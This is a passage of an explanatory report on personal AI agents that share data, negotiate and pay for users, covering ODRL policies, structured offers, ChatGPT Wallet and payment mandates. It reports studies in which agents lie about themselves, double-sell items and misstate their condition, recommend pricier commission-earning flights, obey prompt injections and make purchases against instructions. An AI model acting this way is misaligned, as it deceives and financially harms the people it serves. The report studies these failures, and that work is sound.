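data:         Maya's name and travel dates
from:         Maya
to:           the airline
permission:   use for this booking
prohibition:  use for marketing, or pass to other companies
duty:         delete 90 days after the return flight
```

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a web standard, structures a policy as a set of permissions, prohibitions and duties. Each rule names an action and the data it concerns, and can also specify the parties involved and limits such as a purpose or a date. The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) provides shared terms for purposes, kinds of personal data and ways of processing them, so that both sides mean the same thing by "marketing". The two agents can then compare terms before sharing any data. If the airline's policy includes sharing with partner hotels, the software can detect the conflict, and Maya's agent can withhold the data or ask her.

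Wright planned to use ODRL and DPV for the terms of use that his prototype still lacked.

The airline can break its promise to follow these terms once it has a copy of the data. Bonatti and colleagues give the example of a supermarket that learns of a customer's severe allergy and sells the information, which raises the price of her life insurance. They suggest that personal agents could later audit whether recipients kept their promises. An outside audit can't detect every breach, but Maya could give each company a different email address and see which address starts to receive advertisements. The signed terms would then be evidence for a complaint.

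### Memory and the provider's access

An agent's long-term memory can carry information from one setting into another. If the agent notes that Maya visits a clinic on Wednesdays so that it can avoid scheduling clashes, the program may load that note months later while the agent writes to her head of department. By then the note may lack the details that made its first use proper, such as where it came from and why the agent needed it. The controls above help only if they also cover memory. The minimiser must select from stored notes as it does from the calendar, and each note should record its source and purpose. Goel and Gurevych did not test long-term memory, so their leakage rates don't include this risk.

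These controls restrict what reaches the airline, but they limit what the provider can see only if the part that selects the data runs outside the provider's systems. If the model runs on the provider's computers, everything it reads has already been sent there. AirGapAgent doesn't change this, because its minimiser must read all the data to choose what to share. Usage terms could cover the provider too, but they would again be only a promise.

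Maya could run the minimiser on her own phone and send the provider only what it selects. That requires a smaller model, which may choose less well. In Bagdasarian and colleagues' test, the smaller Gemini Pro supplied 65.5% of the necessary facts, against 88.7% for Gemini Ultra. Software on her phone could also disguise names and addresses before sending the data, as Inrupt says its Charlie does. But a conference programme and a travel date may still identify a speaker whose name is disguised.

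### Whether users should keep their own data

Personal agents could instead work from a personal data store, a collection of the user's data that she controls and is separate from any one provider. Such stores are called pods in Solid, a project led by Berners-Lee. Bonatti and colleagues propose a store that holds the data as a graph of linked facts and uses ODRL policies to specify which facts an agent may use and for what purpose. They present it as a compromise between giving agents unrestricted access to personal data and giving them none. When they wrote in 2025, OpenAI's Operator handed control back to the user whenever a task needed a login or payment details. With a store, the user could decide in advance which of these details the agent may use.

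Bonatti and colleagues also argue that one person's data is worth more to that person than to any company she deals with, although companies can learn more from the data of millions of people. A store would make it easier for Maya to change providers, too, because her preferences and history would not be locked inside the old agent.

One objection to such a store is that holding Maya's passport number, medical history and messages together makes it a better target for thieves than any of the separate accounts it draws on. Somebody also has to host it, secure it and restore it after a failure. It doesn't remove the copies that airlines, clinics and shops keep for their own purposes, and people may not use the control it offers. Bonatti and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to prefer broad rules, such as accepting all cookies, because detailed ones take effort. They expect agents to negotiate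 the details for their users, but then the user must trust the agent to set the limits on its own access.

A store would help Maya most if she uses several agents or expects to change provider, since she can set her rules once and withdraw an agent's access in one place. It does less to prevent the leak to the airline, because it can hide the clinic entry from a flight-booking agent only if its rules let the agent see which days are free without seeing why the others are busy. If the rules grant access to the whole calendar, the agent can still type the appointment into the airline's form.

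## Reaching agreements with other agents

Once Maya's agent has settled what it may reveal, it still has to agree on a flight with the airline's agent. Their exchange might go like this:

1. Maya's agent finds the airline's agent through the airline's website and checks that it is genuine.
2. It writes that its user wants to fly on Thursday, return on Sunday and carry a poster tube in the cabin.
3. The airline's agent describes a flight and adds that the airline is almost always on time.
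4. Maya's agent decides which of these statements to rely on.
5. It asks for a lower fare, and the airline's agent agrees, refuses or suggests something else.
6. The agents record the terms, Maya approves them, and her agent accepts.

Plain language suits the early steps because a booking form has fields only for what its designer expected, which may not include a poster tube. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of simulated markets, points out that a business may not list every version of a product on its website, and that agents can easily find out by asking. Open conversation can also lead to deals that no form allows for, but a model can invent facts in it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where agents traded employees' belongings, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. During the exchange, one of the agents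 falsely claimed that it had replied slowly because it was busy moving house.

### Turning a conversation into an offer

Say the airline's agent writes, "We can do Thursday at 10 o'clock for $430, bag included, and it's flexible." As in Wright's example, "10 o'clock" could be 10:00 or 22:00, and "flexible" could mean that changes are free or merely possible. The two models may read the sentence differently without either asking about it, and Maya would find out at the airport. The airline should therefore send the offer as a structured record:

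```
offer:         A-7731, valid until 18:00 today
outbound:      Thursday 4 March 2027, departs 10:00 local time
return:        Sunday 7 March 2027, departs 16:30 local time
total price:   430.00 USD, taxes and fees included
cabin bag:     1, up to 8 kg, included
checked bag:   25.00 USD each way
changes:       40.00 USD, until 24 hours before departure
refund:        none
signature:     made with the airline's key
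```

Ordinary code can check 10:00 against Maya's calendar. The record also shows that the included bag is the cabin bag, so the trip costs $480 with a checked bag. Wright adds that exact terms make it harder for either side to reinterpret the agreement later.

The airline's model can still enter 22:00 by mistake if it fills in the record from its own conversation, and the error will look more official than before. It is safer if the model only chooses which flight to offer and the airline's booking system supplies the terms.

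Magentic Marketplace separates talk from terms in a similar way. Agents send each other free text, but a business makes an offer in a separate message that lists items, quantities and prices. The customer's agent accepts by sending a payment that names the offer's number, so it accepts one fixed set of terms. If the airline's agent promised a free checked bag in the chat and the record charges $25, Maya's agent should request a corrected offer before it accepts. (Whether the chat promise binds the airline anyway is a legal question.)

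Both sides should then sign and keep the same record. If their records differed, a dispute over the deal would be very hard to settle. Stewart Gloster and colleagues list disputes between automated systems among the problems companies have yet to solve.

### Which claims to believe

In Wright's prototype, the rules in Nigel's agent treat Jun's signed calendar as fact. The agent uses the accompanying message from Jun's agent only as context for the language model. The same calendar entries can be listed in different orders, so the software puts them into a standard form before signing them or checking the signature. The signature only shows who made a claim, so the calendar could still be wrong, for example if Jun forgot to enter a dentist's appointment.

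An agent therefore needs the rules that Wright planned to add, about whom to believe on which subject. For Maya's agent, they might look like this:

| The airline's claim | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The fare is $430 | Believes it if the offer is signed and still valid |
| The flight leaves at 10:00 | Believes it, and checks again before the trip |
| 98% of our flights are on time | Looks for figures from an aviation authority |
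| Our competitor is about to cancel its flights | Ignores it unless the competitor or an independent source confirms it |
| You need no vaccinations | Asks a health authority |

The fare is partly a promise, so the airline can make it true by honouring it, but the punctuality figure describes past performance and may be wrong even if it is signed. If the airline copied the figure from an aviation authority, Maya's agent should check the authority's signature on it, because the airline's signature shows only that the airline passed the figure on.

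Some claims also need better evidence of how they were made. Wright gives the example of an insurer that accepts a customer's financial details only with proof that she entered them while logged in with two-factor authentication. The insurer then has some assurance that the details came from the customer and not from someone who had only her password, though it still doesn't know whether she told the truth.

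Without such rules, the agent depends on its model's judgement. Bansal and colleagues tested this by having businesses claim fake awards, invent reviews or warn of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models sent more money to businesses that used them, and when a business's description contained a prompt injection, they often sent that business all the money.

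Sellers' agents can also deceive buyers without being told to. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents that bought and sold for invented people. After 30 simulated days, they put one of five models in charge of 20 of the agents and ran the market for another week. They tested each model in three markets with three kinds of instruction, which gave 45 runs. The simulator kept its own record of what each agent owned and in what condition.

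Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Of the sales these agents agreed to, 15.4% were confirmed as complete even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated. When the agents were told to exploit other traders, this share rose to 33.4% overall and 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from items the sellers had never held. Even without an instruction to cheat, sales targets and deadlines made every model more likely to promise the same item to more than one buyer.

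A signature on each listing would not have helped, because the sellers would have signed the false ones too. It is easier to prevent sellers from promising the same item to more than one buyer. The simulated market did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, and sales that people arrange by message often don't either. If the platform had reserved the item, a second acceptance would have failed. Likewise, Maya's agent should treat the deal as done only when the airline's booking system has assigned her a seat, regardless of what the airline's agent has written.

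### Words that the agents don't share

Flights are an easy case because airlines already use common codes for airports and flights. The bakery's case is harder because its agent asks three wholesalers for "strong flour", and one uses the term for anything above 12% protein while another uses it for anything above 13%. Each sends a valid record that contains `type: strong`. The bakery's software finds three matching offers and picks the cheapest, which has too little protein for the bread to rise.

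A shared vocabulary solves this by giving each term a published definition, as the Data Privacy Vocabulary does for uses of personal data. But nobody can publish definitions for everything people might want to trade. Wright suggests that agents could write a new vocabulary when they meet a new kind of task, with language models doing much of the drafting. He leaves open how two agents would settle on the same concepts, and how people could supervise this without constant interruptions.

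A new definition also consists of words that need interpreting. If the wholesaler's agent explains that strong flour is "suitable for bread", the bakery's agent has to interpret "suitable". The two can agree on the wording and still disagree about a case that neither has mentioned. Here, the bakery's agent can avoid relying on the word by asking for something measurable, such as the protein content, or about a specific case, such as whether the wholesaler would take back a sack that fails in a sourdough. South and colleagues' accounting agent offers similar protection by restating a permission in its own terms for approval. These methods only find misunderstandings that someone thinks to look for.

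Magentic Marketplace doesn't measure how often such misunderstandings happen. It builds its menus from the customers' requests, so both sides use the same names for the same dishes.

### What the communication protocols guarantee

In 1997, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) published an Agent Communication Language so that agents from different organisations could rely on defined meanings (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen). Each message has a type, such as "inform" or "propose", and the standard specifies what a sender must believe or intend when it uses that type. For example, an airline's agent that informs a customer of a departure time is supposed to believe that the time is correct. But the customer can't inspect the beliefs of the airline's software, and if that software is a language model, it is unclear what there would be to inspect.

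The table compares the two research systems with newer protocols, which guarantee less. Bansal and colleagues list the main ones: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools; Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which connect agents to one another; and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

| Protocol or system | Meaning | Belief | Commitment |
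|---|---|---|---|
| FIPA's language | Defines types of message, but not the subject matter | The sender should believe what it states, but nobody can check | Has message types for making and accepting proposals |
| MCP | Fixes the format of a tool's inputs | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| A2A, ACP and ANP | Fix how messages travel, but not what their contents mean | At most, show who sent a message | No guarantee about the terms of a deal |
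| AP2 | Fixes the format of a purchase mandate | Signatures show who approved it | A signed mandate records the approval |
| Magentic Marketplace | Fixes the format of items, quantities and prices | No guarantee | A payment accepts one numbered offer |
| Wright's prototype | Uses formal statements with published vocabularies | Rules decide which signed claims to accept | Both agents record the accepted proposal |

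Two agents can follow the A2A protocol correctly and still disagree about what "10 o'clock" means. The companies that run them have to add a format for offers, a shared vocabulary and rules for what each agent should believe.

### Whether agents compare offers

With clear offers in hand, an agent still has to choose well. In Magentic Marketplace, up to 100 customers' agents look for a restaurant or building contractor among up to 300 businesses. Each customer wants certain items and features, such as empanadas and free parking. The researchers score each purchase as

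utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, an agent that finds it for $18 at a restaurant with parking earns its customer $22. The same $18 meal at a restaurant without parking costs the customer $18 and earns nothing.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total utility when they were given the three best-matching businesses. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, but still better than an agent that bought the cheapest matching menu without checking the features. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, total utility in the larger restaurant market fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

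One likely reason is that the agents rarely waited for later offers, taking the first of three between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely taking the third. Bansal and colleagues summarise this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but the ratio was only 4.5 in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose contractors and took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Customers lose nothing by taking the first offer if the others are no better, so these percentages don't show how much customers lost. But they do give businesses a reason to spend money on faster replies rather than on lower prices.

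These were 2025 models, and newer ones may wait longer before choosing, but Maya doesn't have to depend on that. Because the offers are structured records, her agent's program can hold them all until a deadline, remove those that break her conditions and sort the rest by total price before the model sees any of them.

### Bargaining and spending limits

Agents show a different weakness when they haggle. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained with one another over electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer and seller both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail.

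Buyers' agents exceeded their budgets in 0.36% of cases with GPT-4o mini and 11.76% with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but only when the budget was below the retail price. They tended to accept any price within the budget, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, though their instructions said to do so only if necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price.

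Maya's $600 limit should therefore stay in the policy engine, where the model that talks to the airline can't access or reveal it. That model can work from a target instead, such as the lowest fare another airline has offered.

The program should also limit the number of rounds, since some of Zhu and colleagues' buyers kept asking for discounts long after the seller had named its lowest price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures this kind of delay in simulated supply contracts. Agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took an average of 2.98 rounds, while perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. The agents secured 95.4% of the possible gains from trade before subtracting the cost of delay and 66.2% after. The second figure depends on the cost the researchers assigned to each round. A few extra messages about a flight do far less harm unless the fare changes in the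 meantime.

Knowing what the other side wants doesn't help current agents as much as it should. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents worked out their counterpart's preferences accurately and early, yet often made concessions without getting anything comparable in return. If the airline wants to fill its six o'clock flight and Maya doesn't mind getting up early, her agent should offer to take that flight in exchange for a free checked bag, but it may well take the flight without asking for anything. In the study, the final terms also depended heavily on the opening offers. When agents were told to name what they wanted in return for each concession, their individual messages looked shrewder, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

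### When the other side has a better model

The airline can probably afford a stronger model than Maya's. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much money people lose by using the weaker model, based on 39 negotiations that every pairing of models had completed. Against DeepSeek-R1, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did. Sellers with weaker models lost more, between 7% and 14% of the price. At 2%, Maya would pay about $9 extra on a $430 fare.

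Project Deal found a larger gap with real goods. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each, had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and let their agents trade for a week without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Three other markets ran in parallel for comparison. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

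For the same item, Opus got an average of $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling agents to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction.

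People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is perfectly fair, and those with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results from Haiku. The participants were all volunteers employed by the company that made both models, and the sums were small, so the size of the gap may differ in other markets.

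Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tried the same idea with books that employees in six offices wanted to give away. The choice of model again affected negotiation outcomes more than the instructions did. But the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. Project Deal had a similar problem, when one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

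Maya can protect herself from a poor bargain better than those employees could, because her agent can look up what other airlines charge for the same journey and, if the fare is too high, buy elsewhere without haggling. A used bicycle or a year's contract for flour has no such public price, so the bakery may never learn that a better agent would have paid less.

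## Paying on the user's behalf

Once Maya's agent has a signed offer for the $430 flight, it has to pay. Before money moves, a payment system must establish that the card belongs to the person paying and that the cardholder approved this purchase. When Maya buys a ticket herself, entering her card details on a page that shows the flight and the price is evidence of both.

An agent can use Maya's own card and account to make a purchase she never wanted. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the provider's show the instruction, and the payment service's show a charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task. If the user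 gave the agent access to her account weeks earlier, the retailer sees a valid access token and can't know that she has now told the agent not to buy.

Giving the agent a card number would make this worse, for the same reasons as giving it a password. Newer payment systems therefore keep the number away from the agent and record the approval separately.

### How ChatGPT Wallet works

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, in partnership with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works through dots, OpenAI's personal agents. If Maya used one and the airline accepted it, the purchase would go like this:

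1. Maya adds her card once, in a secure form and not in the chat. Her bank may ask her to verify it (Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*).
2. The agent finds the flight and fills in the airline's checkout page up to the payment.
3. ChatGPT shows her the merchant, the items, the total and the card it will charge.
4. She approves with her face, her fingerprint or a similar check, and the wallet records what she has authorised the agent to buy.
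5. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
6. The agent pays with the token through the airline's ordinary checkout, and the charge goes to her real card.
7. The airline confirms the booking. Approval alone doesn't mean that the order has gone through, as CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) points out.

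Neither the agent nor the airline receives the real card number. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), no earlier wallet both hid the card from the agent and required a security check for every purchase. Myle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI Agent Payments* notes that nobody has independently verified this claim. He also reports that OpenAI's privacy notice allows the company to receive payment tokens and limited card information. The merchant still gets what it needs to fulfil the order, such as an address and contact details.

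Business Today describes the token as single-use, so a stolen token is much less useful to a thief than a stolen card number. But a hijacked agent could try to spend the token at another shop before it pays the airline. To prevent this, the network would have to tie the token to the merchant and amount that Maya approved. Visa's tokens for OpenAI's agents are bound to a specific agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. That stops a thief's program from using the token, but it doesn't stop the agent itself from misusing the token if it is hijacked.

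The wallet is available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who are at least 18. They need a US billing address and an eligible US credit card, not a debit card (Journal du Net's *OpenAI dévoile ChatGPT Wallet aux abonnés ChatGPT Pro américains* (2026)). Business Today reports that users can already set spending limits, but other accounts of the launch say these will come later. For now, the agent needs approval for each purchase.

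Cardholders keep their usual rewards and their protection in eligible disputes, for example over a defective item. Myle finds that the launch materials don't fully address mistakes by the agent, such as a wrong quantity or an unwanted substitution. If the approval screen shows a wrong date and Maya reads it, she should notice the error, but she won't notice that the agent left out a cheaper flight.

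In OpenAI's earlier design, Instant Checkout, ChatGPT sent the order to the merchant's own system, and the merchant accepted or declined it and processed the payment through its existing provider (OpenAI). Fortune (2026) reports that the feature was limited to selected merchants, who considered its 4% fee on each transaction too expensive. OpenAI shelved it in early 2026. The new wallet uses a shop's existing checkout page, and OpenAI takes no share of the purchase for now.

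### Mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The record in ChatGPT Wallet belongs to one company's product. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 so that agents, merchants and payment companies could exchange the same kind of proof whoever built them. A mandate is a signed record of what a user asked an agent to buy or approved for purchase, and the first version of the protocol had three kinds:

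| Mandate | Who signs it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | The user | What the agent may buy, and on what conditions |
| Cart mandate | The merchant, then the user if she is present | The exact items, price and merchant |
| Payment mandate | The user | The payment method and amount, and for the bank and card network, that an agent took part and whether the user was present |

If Maya is present, the airline commits to the price by signing a cart containing the $430 flight. She sees the cart on her phone and signs it with a key stored there. The airline then checks that her signature is valid and covers the same cart, so neither the agent nor anyone else can have changed the flight or the price in between.

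Intent mandates cover purchases made while the user is away. Suppose Maya will be teaching all afternoon and wants the agent to buy a ticket as soon as a suitable fare appears. She signs the conditions beforehand, and the agent presents them to the airline with the cart. The airline checks that the cart meets the conditions and that the mandate hasn't expired. If it has doubts, it can require her to come back and confirm.

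In simplified form, her mandate might contain:

```
request:       "Book a return flight to the conference
                for at most $600"
merchants:     any airline
product:       one return flight to the conference city
dates:         out Thursday 4 March 2027, back Sunday 7 March
price limit:   600.00 USD, taxes and fees included
refundable:    not required
confirmation:  not required
card:          payment token for Maya's card
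expires:       Friday at 18:00
signature:     made with Maya's key
```

The $430 flight meets every condition. But suppose Maya is happy for the agent to buy a refundable ticket on its own and wants it to ask before buying a nonrefundable one. She can't specify that with these fields. If she makes refundability a requirement, the mandate excludes the $430 flight. If she requires confirmation, the agent must ask her about refundable tickets too, even though she is teaching.

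Maya could add the condition to `request`, which is in plain language, but then a model has to interpret it and the airline's software can't reliably check it. Her own policy engine could enforce it by holding the payment for approval, but the airline and the bank would then have no record of the condition. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, uses almost the same condition, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", as an example of what mandates should include. A new field would be enough for this condition. The trade-offs Wagman also wants included, such as how much money would make up for a five o'clock departure, are harder to put into fields because Maya may not know the answer until she sees the flights.

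Even a mandate with the right fields would only record what Maya authorised. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, describes a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. Every payment was within the budget, and every merchant supplied what the agent ordered. A signature on the budget can't show whether the agent understood the family's wishes or acted in their interest. A mandate that included the dates, though, could have prevented part of this failure by letting the airline reject the flights for the wrong weekend.

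### What the card networks ask for

Mandates are useful only if payment companies recognise agents and know how to use the evidence mandates provide. When Mastercard introduced its Agent Pay programme in April 2025, it said agents would have to be registered and verified before they could pay. Registration lets a payment network trace a payment to the agent's provider and block that provider's agents if they cause trouble.

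Visa agreed in June 2026 to build its payment services into OpenAI's products. Visa says it supplies the payment tokens, authorises transactions, identifies the agents and monitors for fraud, while the consumer or business sets spending limits and the thresholds above which the agent needs approval. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Visa also handles chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment that the cardholder disputes.

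Banks worry about disputes in which a customer overspends, receives the wrong item, or claims that she never authorised the purchase (WCCB Charlotte's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*). Fraud checks that look for stolen cards help little here, because both the card and the customer are genuine. To settle such a claim, the bank needs proof of what the customer instructed the agent to do.

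Luitel sets out five conditions for proof that would settle the case of the shirt. A record must tie the user's account to a particular agent and task, and contain limits for that task alone. The records of the provider, the retailer and the payment service must link to one another. Someone must check the limits before each action, and any later change to the records must be detectable. The provider would keep the original request and turn it into limits such as "no purchase", which the user would approve before the agent starts. A retailer that received those limits with the order would have refused the order.

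ChatGPT Wallet meets some of these conditions. It ties a user's approval to one purchase before the payment. However, OpenAI has described only a record of the purchase, which may differ from the user's original request. If Maya asked for an aisle seat and absent-mindedly approved a middle one, the record would count against her unless the provider had also kept her request.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the United States in July 2026, may require some of this evidence. As Luitel explains in Fortune, the bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. But the bill doesn't expressly require records that can be linked across the companies involved.

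### Whether to approve every purchase

Approving each purchase limits the damage an agent can do. If Maya reads the screen, the agent can't buy anything she would recognise as wrong, and if she approves a bad ticket by mistake, she loses only the price of that ticket. Each approval also gives the bank better evidence than a permission she granted weeks ago.

Wagman replies that an agent which needs approval for every purchase is "a faster checkout button, not an agent", and argues that the safeguard shouldn't last. That description understates what the agent does for Maya. It has read her calendar, compared the fares, questioned the airline's agent and filled in the form, and she spends a few seconds approving the purchase. Some respondents to Wheeler and colleagues' survey asked for this arrangement.

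The criticism is stronger for urgent purchases. Concert tickets may sell out while the user is asleep, and a fare may rise while Maya is teaching. If the agent needs her fingerprint to pay, it can track the fare but can't buy the ticket until she approves.

It also applies to repeat purchases. Suppose the bakery's agent places 150 orders a year, averaging $150 each, and 2% of them are wrong. If checking each order takes $1 worth of an employee's attention, the checks cost $150 a year. If she catches all three wrong orders, she saves up to $450. If she has got used to approving orders and catches only one in four of the wrong ones, she saves about $110 on average, which is less than the checks cost. The savings are smaller if the wholesaler takes back unopened flour.

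The bakery would do better if its agent asked only about orders that differ from the previous one in product, quantity or price. That might mean 15 prompts a year, which the employee would be more likely to read. For Maya's five flights, checking every payment takes little time and can prevent an expensive mistake. The right policy depends on how often someone buys, how similar the purchases are and whether they can be reversed, so a single rule for all of a wallet's users will suit some of them badly.

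### Limits set in advance

OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents handle purchases entirely. Users would approve purchases in advance within limits on spending, categories or time periods, with biometric checks and authorisation records as additional safeguards (The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*). Amazon already makes automatic purchases this way at a price the customer has chosen, but only for one known item at a time.

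Each kind of limit leaves a gap. A limit on each purchase doesn't cap the total, which is why Maya's policy engine adds up her payments. A time limit restricts when the agent can buy, but a hijacked agent needs only a few seconds to make a purchase. Category limits are the least precise, because a card payment normally carries a code for the merchant's line of business, not a list of what the customer bought. If a wallet relied on these codes, permission to pay airlines would cover seat upgrades and gift vouchers as well as flights.

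Suppose Maya lets the agent spend up to $600 in total on travel until Friday. It could still buy the $595 premium fare from the planted review, a $430 flight for the wrong weekend, or a hotel room she doesn't need. All of these purchases are within her limits on amount, category and time. To exclude them, she has to specify the route, the dates and the number of tickets, which amounts to writing a mandate for this one trip. General limits make more sense for the bakery, which buys the same dozen products from the same three wholesalers. Even so, a list of products and suppliers would protect it better than a category.

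Before it relaxes the approval rule, OpenAI would need to know how often its agents prepare a purchase that the user rejects. Rejections at the approval screen would be a useful measure, and the small launch should produce some. They would not include bad purchases that users approved without reading, so OpenAI would also have to count returns and disputes.

Another way to cap the loss is to give the agent a purse with a fixed amount of money. MoonPay's PayBox, launched in July 2026, does this for users of Claude and ChatGPT, who fund it from a bank account or with cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2026). The agent can buy from any merchant that has adapted its systems for agents. If Maya puts $600 in the purse, the agent can't spend $640, whatever instructions it reads on a web page. But it can spend all $600 on the wrong thing, and that money may be harder to recover than a disputed card payment.

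### How often agents actually pay

So far, agents place very few orders with the companies that have given figures. In the week of Halloween 2026, Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries. Agents accounted for 500 Uber Eats orders and four rides, or about one in 635,000 of the total, according to Campbell (2026) in *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. DoorDash has also reported low numbers. Perez notes in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that shopping is among the most common activities on Meta's Muse, which has more than 10 million users. However, this means AI-assisted shopping, which includes people who use the agent to compare products and then make the payment themselves.

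These figures come from before ChatGPT Wallet launched or from its first days, so they are weak evidence of what demand will be once paying becomes easy. They do mean that nobody yet has much experience of agents' payments going wrong on a large scale.

Some purchases will fail even after the user has approved them. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may mistake a legitimate agent for a criminal and decline or cancel the order. Retailers spent years tuning their defences to stop automated checkouts and now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). OpenAI has asked websites to recognise its agents' signed requests through Web Bot Auth and is working with four fraud-prevention companies and three payment providers to reduce false alarms.

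Other companies deliberately refuse agents. Besides Amazon, they include the financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Two days before ChatGPT Wallet launched, United Airlines announced that it would ban unauthorised personal agents from booking its flights, whether on its own site or through travel agencies. It said that customers who share their login details risk unintended purchases, account changes and lost air miles. It also argued that an agent checking in a passenger could break federal rules, including those on luggage (CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*).

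ChatGPT Wallet addresses only part of United's complaint. It keeps the card number from the agent and prevents purchases without approval, but an agent that logs in to Maya's account could still change her details or spend her miles, since neither requires a card. Delegated access through OAuth would address that risk if United offered it. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told CBS News that United also has commercial reasons to object, because flight searches cost airlines money and the company doesn't want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers.

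Southwest, by contrast, lets ChatGPT users view its flights and continue to its website from the app. If only United flies the route to Maya's conference, her agent can find a fare and check the flight times against her calendar, but she will have to buy the ticket herself.

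## Whose interests the agent serves

Maya can approve a payment and still get a $590 flight that earns her provider a commission, if the approval screen leaves out an equally good one at $430. That booking is disloyal because the agent put someone else's gain ahead of her interests. An agent that misses the cheaper flight because it misread a page is incompetent. Such mistakes will favour different airlines at different times, while a disloyal agent's choices will tend to favour whoever benefits from them. One booking can't show whether an agent is disloyal or incompetent, and tests of competence may not show it either, because they would count any valid ticket under $600 as correct. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling models to work advertisements into their answers lowered their scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

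*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) calls such disloyalty the agentic loyalty problem. It distinguishes loyalty from alignment, which developers usually define as being helpful, honest and harmless. An agent that books the $590 flight may have completed the task without lying, but it has served its provider at Maya's expense.

Commissions are only one of the influences on an agent's choice:

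| Who influences the choice | How | What could happen to Maya |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Commissions, advertising and partnerships | The provider tells the model to favour partner airlines |
| The platform on which the agent searches | Ranking, badges and default options | A travel site puts its most profitable fare first |
| The seller | Descriptions written to appeal to models | An airline rewrites its fare page until agents choose it more often |
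| Nobody | Habits the model acquired in training | The model prefers whatever is in the top row |

Maya pays $160 too much in each case, but the remedies differ. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, suggest disclosure for paid advertising, antitrust enforcement for companies that favour their own products, and better security against outsiders who steer the model. Unintended behaviour can also become disloyalty if the provider discovers that it is profitable and doesn't correct it.

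### When the provider earns a commission

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested a case very close to Maya's. They gave 23 models the role of a booking assistant whose company earns commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a comparable one at about half the price.

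Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged.

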